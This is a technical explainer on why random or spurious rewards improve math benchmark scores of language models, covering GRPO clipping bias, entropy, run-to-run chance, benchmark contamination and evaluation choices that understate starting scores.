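$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Published versions of the formula differ slightly. The one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, and Chen and colleagues do not divide by the response length $|y_i|$.

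Suppose a fair coin sets each reward. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a group gives an equally likely set of rewards and reverses the sign of every advantage. Each advantage is therefore distributed symmetrically about zero and has a mean of zero, although its average absolute value in a group of 16 is about 0.97.

If the rewards come from a biased coin, the distribution of each response's advantage is no longer symmetric, but its mean is still zero, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every response has the same chance of being rewarded.

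Without clipping, each token contributes $w_{i,t}A_i$ to the objective. Shao and colleagues used each response in only one of the eight updates per batch, so its ratio $w_{i,t}$ depended on updates from other responses and hardly at all on its own random reward. Since the advantage $A_i$ averages zero under random rewards, the average contribution is also zero. Dividing by the standard deviation or the response length does not change this, because neither favours one response over another when rewards are random. Clipping is therefore the only part of the formula that can give the average update a direction.

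### How clipping creates a bias

Taking the minimum makes clipping one-sided. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, a negative advantage can't lower it further, but a positive one can still raise it.

| Probability ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect of random rewards |
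|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token's probability | No effect | Upward push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Lowers it | Downward push |

Averaged over the coin flips, a token's contribution to the update is proportional to

$$m\,b(w)\,\nabla_\theta w,\qquad b(w)=\begin{cases}+1 & w<0.8\\ 0 & 0.8\le w\le 1.2\\ -1 & w>1.2\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 in a group of 16. On average, clipping pushes a token back toward its old probability once it has strayed too far.

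Clipping does not affect all tokens equally. A token with an old probability of 0.01 can cross both of its limits, 0.008 and 0.012. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token at 0.85, whose upper limit would be $0.85\times1.2=1.02$. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches that limit, and clipping its own updates can only push its probability up. The same is true of every token with an old probability above $1/1.2\approx0.83$.

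The example shows the direction of the bias but probably not its main source, because a likely token's probability rarely falls far enough to trigger the upward push. The model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits. Lowering a token's probability from 0.85 to its lower limit of 0.68 requires its logit to fall by 0.98. Raising a probability from 0.01 to its upper limit of 0.012 requires a rise of only 0.18, so clipping should act mostly on unlikely tokens.

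For unlikely tokens, the downward push should be somewhat stronger than the upward one. The upper limit is slightly closer, at a logit change of about 0.18 compared with 0.22 for the lower limit. The gradient of the ratio is also proportional to the ratio, so a push is 1.5 times as strong at a ratio of 1.2 as at 0.8. Holding unlikely tokens down leaves more probability for the likely ones.

Clipping can bias training only when the model is updated more than once per batch. At the first update the model has not yet changed, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. With eight updates per batch, clipping can affect only the last seven.

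### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from random-reward training in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged each update to cover the whole batch, or shrank the batch to the size of one update. The last two methods remove clipping by leaving only one update per batch. With clipping, accuracy and the share of answers containing code both rose. None of the three runs without clipping reproduced these increases within 650 steps.

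They also repeated unclipped training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, with little or no improvement on average.

Using one update per batch also slows learning, because the model changes once per batch instead of eight times. Switching clipping off in the training code avoids this problem, which makes it the cleanest of the three tests. It also removed the reliable gain. In the Interconnects post, the co-author writes that the team had hoped to find that clipping raised scores by making the model more likely to write code, and that the test showed exactly this.

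Their run that rewarded only one response in a thousand fits the clipping account less well. Accuracy still rose, even though clipping should have been very rare. So few responses in each batch could change the model that little besides the optimiser's momentum from earlier updates could have moved the ratios away from 1.

### Unbiased algorithms and a two-armed bandit

If clipping causes the effect, algorithms that follow the true gradient should not show it. Oertell and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. One was RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others:

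$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

One method uses a baseline that leaves out the response's own reward, so its estimate of the gradient is unbiased. Another, REBEL, adjusts the model until the difference in reward between two responses predicts how much their relative probability has changed. The other two, PPO and GRPO, use clipping.

RLOO and REBEL improved the model with correct rewards and left its accuracy unchanged with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

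We would also expect one rise and one fall from chance, so the GRPO runs are not evidence of a bias toward correct answers. GRPO moved the model much further than RLOO, but this may be because its random steps were larger, not because of clipping. When half of 16 responses are rewarded, the advantages are ±1 under GRPO and ±0.53 under RLOO. However, an optimiser that rescales gradients would remove much of the resulting difference in step size.

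Their second experiment shows the bias more clearly. It used a two-armed bandit, a task with a single state and two actions, or arms, and gave both arms the same expected reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, was not biased toward either arm, but GRPO drifted toward whichever arm was more likely to be chosen at the start.

This drift comes from the clipping limits. Suppose the arms start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The unlikely arm reaches its upper limit of 0.12 when the difference between the logits shifts by 0.20, and its lower limit of 0.08 when the difference shifts by 0.25 the other way. Random movement therefore triggers the downward push on the unlikely arm sooner than the upward one. The likely arm would have to fall to 0.72 before clipping pushed it up, and by then the unlikely arm would be at 0.28, far above its upper limit. In this example, the downward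 push on the unlikely arm causes the drift.

The bandit experiment shows that GRPO can favour likely actions even when the reward does not, but it leaves open whether this bias is strong enough in a language model to account for a gain of 20 points.

### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same problems, learning rate, batch size and clip ratio as Shao and colleagues, and repeated each experiment several times. Unclipped training often raised accuracy on MATH-500, whereas clipped training could lower it. In their runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. The usual rate in GRPO training is higher, though still below 1%.

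Removing clipping also made training less stable. Chen and colleagues used random rewards and no clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients grew uncontrollably and accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that clipping keeps training stable but that the model does not learn anything from it.

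These results contradict those of Shao and colleagues, and differences in set-up don't obviously explain why. Chen and colleagues say the main difference is that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, while Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. But Shao and colleagues write that they used the default Qwen2.5-Math prompt, which includes this instruction.

The experiments by Oertell and colleagues differed more. Chen and colleagues point out that these experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on different problems, and used half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate of the other two studies. A lower learning rate makes the random steps smaller, so a flat curve is more likely with any algorithm. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

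### Is the clipping term too small to matter?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to raise accuracy. They split the objective for one response into the part that would be there without clipping, $N_{\text{raw}}$, and the correction that the upper limit adds, $C^{+}_{\text{tot}}$. For responses of 4,096 tokens in groups of 16, with clipping on 0.1% of tokens, they calculate

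$$\frac{\mathbb E\,|N_{\text{raw}}|}{\mathbb E\,|C^{+}_{\text{tot}}|}\;\gtrsim\;17.15$$

The unclipped part is thus at least 17 times as large as the correction, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The comparison uses absolute values, so it ignores sign. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is positive as often as negative and averages zero. The correction applies only when the advantage is positive, so it always has the same sign. Over many updates, the correction can therefore outweigh the unclipped part, even though it is smaller in absolute value.

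A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose each update has a steady part of size 1 and a random part of size 17. After $n$ updates, the steady parts add up to $n$, while the random parts typically add up to about $17\sqrt n$. The two are equal when

$$n=17\sqrt n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=17^2=289$$

A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates. After that many, the steady part would be almost three times as large as the random part. Each update also averages over 128 responses, which would shrink the random part further.

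This does not prove that clipping caused the gain. The calculation assumes that the bias points the same way in every update, but different updates involve different tokens, so their effects may partly cancel. The ratio of 17 is also only a lower limit. If the true ratio were 170, the steady part would need about 29,000 updates to catch up. Even a steady bias raises accuracy only if the behaviour it favours is better than the alternatives.

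The estimate of 17 has two weaknesses. It uses the learning rate for the network's weights, $5\times10^{-7}$, as if it were the step size for a direct change in token probabilities. It also covers only the upper clipping limit, although the upward push on a token with probability 0.85 comes from the lower limit. The strongest evidence against the clipping account therefore comes from the experiments in which accuracy rose without clipping.

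### What clipping does to entropy

Clipping has a clearer effect on policy entropy. For the choice of a single token, the entropy is

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, random rewards steadily lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when clipping was on and raised it when clipping was off.

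Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding a likely token usually concentrates the distribution and lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token usually flattens it and raises entropy. Penalties do the opposite. Random rewards don't depend on how likely a token is, so to a first approximation these effects cancel.

What remains is the effect of clipping. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for random rewards in a simplified model of training. In one version of their result, the expected change in entropy is proportional to

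$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-\mathcal H)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-\mathcal H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a token has fallen below the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over such tokens, which is large when they are unlikely. The quantities $p_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are defined the same way for tokens above the upper limit. The entropy $\mathcal H$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over all tokens, so both brackets are positive when clipping acts mainly on unlikely tokens. The lower limit then raises entropy by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens back up, and the upper limit lowers entropy by pushing them back down.

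The direction of the entropy change depends on the model. Pretrained language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, and Park and colleagues show that the result relies on this concentration. Entropy hardly changed in a control with a randomly initialised network, which lacks it. With random rewards, they found that entropy fell in many model families, not only Qwen.

This finding suggests that the upper limit has the larger effect in ordinary training, as it did in the bandit example. The lower limit can reduce entropy by pushing up a likely token, such as the one at 0.85 in the earlier example. But according to Park and colleagues, the lower limit raises entropy overall, because most of the tokens it affects are unlikely.

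The rise in entropy without clipping needs a separate explanation, since the first approximation predicts no change. Chen and colleagues find it in the next term of the approximation. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls on average if $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises if it is outside that range. Any movement from an even split makes the distribution less even, which lowers entropy. If one token has a probability of 0.9, a step toward the middle adds more entropy than an equal step away from it removes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often gives one next token a very high probability, so unclipped random updates tend to raise its entropy.

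Software can change the effective clip ratio. Training programs often store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that records a value near −5 only to the nearest 0.03. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, which tends to lower entropy. So two teams using the same nominal clip ratio could get different amounts of bias, though it is unclear whether this contributed to the dispute.

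Lower entropy could explain the higher scores if the model's most likely behaviour is also its best. Park and colleagues think it is the main cause of gains under random rewards. Rewarding confidence, which helped Qwen models, works in much the same way. Chen and colleagues disagree because accuracy also rose in their unclipped runs, where entropy increased. They also describe a case in which entropy fell and the model settled on worse answers. Lower entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, although it may have contributed in the clipped runs.

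Changing the two clipping limits separately would be a useful test. Petrenko and colleagues report that DAPO, a variant of GRPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.28, keeps entropy stable in ordinary training. If the upper limit causes the gain under random rewards, raising it to 1.28 should weaken the gain.

### How much chance can explain

Under random rewards, each run is a random walk, so separate runs drift apart, typically in proportion to the square root of the number of updates. In the curves that Shao and colleagues published, accuracy wanders this way at first, then rises and stays high.

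The walk can slow down by itself once most responses share a behaviour. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, the net random push on the correct ones, before dividing by the standard deviation, has a variance of

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{4G}$$

Chen and colleagues use this to explain why accurate models fluctuate less. In a group of 16 responses, the variance is 1 when eight are correct, 0.44 when 14 are, and zero when all are. The same formula holds for other behaviours, such as writing code. Once a model has drifted into writing code almost every time, its groups contain few responses without code to reinforce. It will therefore rarely drift back, and any resulting gain can last even if it arose by chance.

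The four runs with different reward probabilities are better evidence against chance, because all of them raised accuracy. If each run were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, all four would raise it only one time in 16.

That figure may overstate the evidence because the model already wrote code in 65% of its answers. If the gain comes from writing more code, and the log-odds of writing code follow a symmetric random walk, a run that starts at 65% would reach 95% before 5% about 60% of the time. All four runs would do so about 13% of the time. Both percentages are rough estimates that do not come from the paper. The replication in *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes chance a less likely explanation, but many more runs with clipping would be a better test.

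How researchers select their results also matters. Suppose random training has no effect on average and the final scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a symmetric random walk, the best checkpoint of a typical run would be about 8 points above the start. The best final score among 16 runs would be about 18 points above it. The unclipped Llama run shows the same problem in practice. Researchers would have reported an 11-point gain if they had stopped at step 100, but a failure if they had stopped well after step 150.

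*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs. It uses two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised data had begun. Each checkpoint wrote a fixed set of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both checkpoints then trained on each set with identical random rewards. Each of the four combinations of checkpoint and response set had 16 runs of 500 updates.

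| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The best run and the average can lead to opposite conclusions. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier checkpoint's responses produced the best single run, but a much smaller average gain than training it on its own responses. That single run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the average across 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. When the later checkpoint trained on its own responses, the 15 runs other than the best gained about 11.7 points on average.

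Average accuracy can rise across random-reward runs even if the updates don't favour correct answers. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. If random training changes accuracy by large amounts in both directions, the average rises because accuracy can't fall below zero.

Mao and colleagues argue that the existing accounts, including clipping, do not explain why training on the same responses and rewards affects two checkpoints so differently. This objection does not rule out clipping as an explanation, because clipping depends on the probabilities that the trained model gives to each token. The same response can therefore be clipped differently in different models.

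Random updates do not always cause such large swings. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and used random rewards to train an even later checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation of all 32 runs.

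## Memorised test questions and underestimated starting scores

Random-reward training can raise a test score without making the model better at mathematics. If the pretraining data contained the test questions, which researchers call contamination, training may only bring out memorised answers. It may also just recover points that a different prompt would have gained without training, if the evaluation scored the untrained model too low.

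### Completing a question from its beginning

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each benchmark question and letting it continue. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly, and how often it contained the correct answer.

One question in MATH-500 asks how many integers $n>1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which stops before $2^{24}$ appears, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word, worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same fragment, Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

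The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

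Guessing cannot account for the high completion rates. Some endings are easy to guess from the first 80% of a question, and Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 questions that way. But when given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of them, while Llama completed 0.6%.

When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model also produced a continuation containing the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. The check was only for the correct value, so a few of these matches may be accidental.

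These results are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions. They don't show that random rewards work by making the model recall that data, but the AIME results of Shao and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since random rewards helped much more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

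Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also good at mathematics, which might explain why even a random reward helps it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that, if so, wrong rewards should help on new problems too. They tested this with the computer-generated arithmetic described earlier, which uses the integers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of them. The full benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps.

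Only the correct reward gave steady gains. The model trained on it eventually received a higher reward per answer than the untrained model did with the best of 16 attempts. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never reached that level even with correct rewards, and wrong rewards pushed it below its starting score. The researchers conclude that Qwen is the stronger model, but that this does not explain why wrong rewards raise its MATH-500 score.

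However, the experiment changed more than whether the test questions were new. The model trained on arithmetic, whereas for MATH-500 it had trained on competition problems. A long expression also leaves little choice of method, so a model that has shifted toward a better way of approaching problems may gain nothing. The results show that random rewards do not reliably improve calculation, but not whether they help with new problems stated in words. Testing that would require training on the same competition problems as before and testing on new ones. AIME 2025 is such a test, though a very small one.

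Wu and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare the model's responses before and after random-reward training. The similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems, and they interpreted this as a sign of recall on MATH-500. This evidence is weaker, because two solutions to a word problem naturally share much of their phrasing, whereas two long calculations diverge as soon as one intermediate number differs.

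Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. According to Wu and colleagues, the memorised answers to MATH-500 already have a high probability, and clipping favours likely tokens. The model then needs to learn little more than the answer format for its score to jump. On ten-step arithmetic, the typical probability is about 0.5, where clipping limits both increases and decreases. This explanation depends on clipping being strong enough to matter, which is disputed.

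### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall in the network itself. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on wrong rewards. Their first measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens following a prompt $X$, it is

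$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. During training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose, meaning that the model assigned higher probability to the answers but became worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

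To find where this change happens, Yan and colleagues ran the original model and replaced one layer's output at a time with the trained model's output for that layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which researchers often regard as a store of facts. Replacing feed-forward outputs restored many more correct answers than replacing attention outputs. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer, and that the layers from 21 on have adapted to pass it along.

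They then changed the weights of the trained model and tested it on questions that they considered leaked.

| Model | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting a layer means returning its feed-forward weights to their original values. Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% throughout. These three layers contribute to the gain, but much of it remains without their new weights.

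In another intervention, the researchers changed the strength of ten neurons in layer 18. Strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4%, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8%. Neither change had a systematic effect on LiveMathBench. The researchers had chosen these neurons partly because their outputs favoured the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them might help a model whether it recalls the answer or calculates it.

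The study's main weakness is that it defines a leaked question as any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it solved through better reasoning. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores changed so much, yet in the partial-prompt test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the benchmark's 272 questions from the first 60%. In the last row of the table, the original model solved 78% of a set of MATH-500 questions, even though the researchers had selected them because it failed them. They attribute this to contamination that was present from the start, but many of the original failures may equally have come from chance or from the way they ran the test.

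Their most careful test suggests that recall accounts for part of the gain. They trained a simple classifier to detect suspected recall from layer 19 activity, and halved the activity of 50 neurons whenever it flagged recall. It flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The test thus ties about 15% of the newly solved questions to this mechanism, though the true share could be higher because halving the activity may not stop recall completely.

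Training also slightly raised the model's score on LiveMathBench, whose questions it cannot have memorised. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to present its solutions in a more standard form.

### How an evaluation can underrate an untrained model

A base model has learned to continue text and may handle an unfamiliar question format badly. Many evaluations wrap each question in a chat template, markers that present it as a turn in a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template greatly lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither of which had trained on conversations. Training with rewards then brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to roughly its score without the template.

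The wording of the prompt matters just as much. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points without any training. This brought the score from 49.4% to 68.8%, two points below the score after 300 steps of random rewards. In the partial-prompt test, the model answered 53.6% of the questions from incomplete versions, so a score of 49.4% on the complete questions must understate what it could do.

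Scores also depend on the program that checks the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. In an audit they describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key but written differently. Under a strict checker, a model loses points for correct answers until it learns the expected notation.

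Limits on response length also lower the scores of models that give needlessly long answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits that developers of reasoning models used on AIME 2024, which ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Training that teaches a model to finish sooner will raise its score under a short limit, even if the model gets no better at mathematics.

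Other settings add noise to the scores of both trained and untrained models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, and a single model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

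If a starting score understates a model's ability, almost any training may raise it. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes a 27.4-point gain on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained only to produce more varied output, with no reward for its answers. Other researchers improved Qwen models by rewarding less varied output. Because opposite objectives both helped, the starting scores were probably easy to raise.

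### Checking the starting scores of seven papers

In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including those on spurious rewards and on training with one example. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official figures or the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation.

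Qwen2.5-Math-7B's standardised starting score on MATH-500 is 64.3%, compared with 49.4% in the spurious-rewards experiments. All the gains are considerably smaller when measured from the higher score.

| Reward | Accuracy after 300 steps | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
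| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column probably understates the gains, because it takes the score before training from one evaluation and the score after training from another. The better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. The audit relied on published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so it gives reason to doubt the size of the reported gains but does not establish their true size.

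The correct starting score is uncertain. Two papers on other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model, close to the standardised figure. Qwen's own report gives 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt, but on the full MATH benchmark, of which MATH-500 is a subset. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 7.7-point lead of correct rewards over random ones, because Shao and colleagues tested both trained models in the same way.

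*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises the audit's findings on each of the other papers, which had similar problems. In a study that rewarded confidence, the untrained model had failed to follow the answer format of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. When it could put its answers in a box instead, it outscored the trained model. In a second study of confidence rewards, the trained model did no better than the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

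Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model prompted without examples to an untrained model prompted with them is not entirely fair. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. This can be difficult. In the one-example study, adding a single solved problem to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the one achieved with random rewards.

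*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. Some of these guesses will earn points on a test that does not penalise wrong answers. The paper also warns that researchers often give the trained model a larger budget than the model they compare it with.

### Answer format outside mathematics

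In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) asked how much of a model's gain on general-knowledge tests after mathematical training comes from where the model writes its answer. Researchers often take such gains as evidence that the training improved the model's general reasoning. The study used publicly released models trained on correct mathematical rewards, so it tests how RLVR gains are measured in general, not the effect of wrong rewards.

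Lyu gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with a sentence giving B as the answer. The trained version also answered B but put the letter in an answer box. A program that reads only the box marks the first response wrong and the second right.

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the measured gain from training depended almost entirely on how a program parsed the same two sets of responses.

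| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Only in the answer box | 30.6 |
| Any clearly stated answer, in the box or the text | 9.8 |
| In the box first, then for letters in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu wrote the second of these programs to treat both models alike, and uses it to define a format share:

$$\text{format share}=\frac{g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

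Here $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain measured by a program from a public code repository and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain measured by Lyu's program. In the example, the format share is $(30.6-9.8)/30.6$, or 68%. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's, so the overall format share was 82%. When other language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program, the share was 77%.

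The format share varies with the scoring program and the model. The 82% comes mostly from programs that look in the box first, and the share was 56% for the one that also accepts letters in the text. All four trained models belong to one family of releases. On a 32B Qwen model trained with a different method, the format share was only 2.1%, because the untrained model already used the box when asked. Lyu also generated new responses instead of rescoring published ones, so the 82% does not measure how much of any published gain is due to format.

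The effect nearly disappeared on mathematics problems with free-form answers. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the responses in which Lyu's program could find an answer contained a box, for both the untrained and the trained models. Misplaced answers therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the low starting score on MATH-500, at least with prompts like Lyu's. But these percentages exclude responses in which the program found no answer, so unfinished and repetitive responses may still have lowered that score.

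### What contamination does not explain

Random or spurious rewards have also produced gains that contamination of Qwen's mathematics benchmarks cannot explain, in settings where recall of leaked answers is impossible or unlikely. Random rewards raised the average accuracy of an OLMo checkpoint on synthetic arithmetic and temporarily raised the score of a Llama model that had been trained on another model's reasoning. In *Mirage or Method?*, spurious rewards helped a Llama model with two kinds of logic puzzles.

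Contamination does not guarantee a gain either. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of them, so its pretraining data must have contained many of the questions. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards did not clearly improve the model, although incorrect labels and format rewards did.

Shao and colleagues instead emphasise that Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes more code as training goes on. This is hard to separate from recall, because Wu and colleagues found valid Python code in some solutions the model wrote from incomplete questions. Its pretraining data may have contained the benchmark questions with solutions in code, so writing more code could also mean reproducing more memorised solutions.

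Altered questions could help distinguish recall from a sound method. If someone changes the numbers in a familiar problem, a model that recalls the solution will tend to give the old answer, while a model with a sound method will give the new one. The Interconnects post recommends MATH-Perturb, a benchmark of modified MATH problems, for this purpose. However, most published analysis of MATH-Perturb covers models already trained to follow instructions, while the large gains from random rewards occurred in a base model.

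### Random rewards as a check on a benchmark

If training on random rewards reliably raises a model's score, a similar gain from a new method is weak evidence that the method works. Gupta and Joshi, like Shao and colleagues, recommend that RLVR studies include random rewards as a baseline and test more than one model family. They also recommend testing for contamination and using benchmarks newer than the model.

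A random-reward run is an unreliable test for contamination. It would have missed the contamination of Qwen2.5-7B and wrongly indicated contamination for OLMo on synthetic arithmetic. A poor prompt or a lucky seed can also produce a gain. The partial-prompt test is more direct and takes less compute because it needs no training, but it can miss questions that the model saw in a different wording.

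The random-reward check is more informative when run on both old and new questions. If the score rises only on questions older than the model, contamination is the most likely cause, as long as the new questions are about as hard. If it rises on both, the model has probably learned to handle the test's format or switched to a better method. The AIME results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit the first pattern, but AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the difference between the gains on old and new questions may amount to only two questions.

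## What the starting model must already be able to do

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must build on something the model can already do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best-studied candidate is its tendency to write code. Other researchers point to general mathematical strength, or to what a model has learned by a given point in pretraining.

### Code that the model cannot run

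In an example from Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short Python program, the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and then the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The model could not run the program, so it had to predict those digits itself. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and measure it by searching responses for the word "python".

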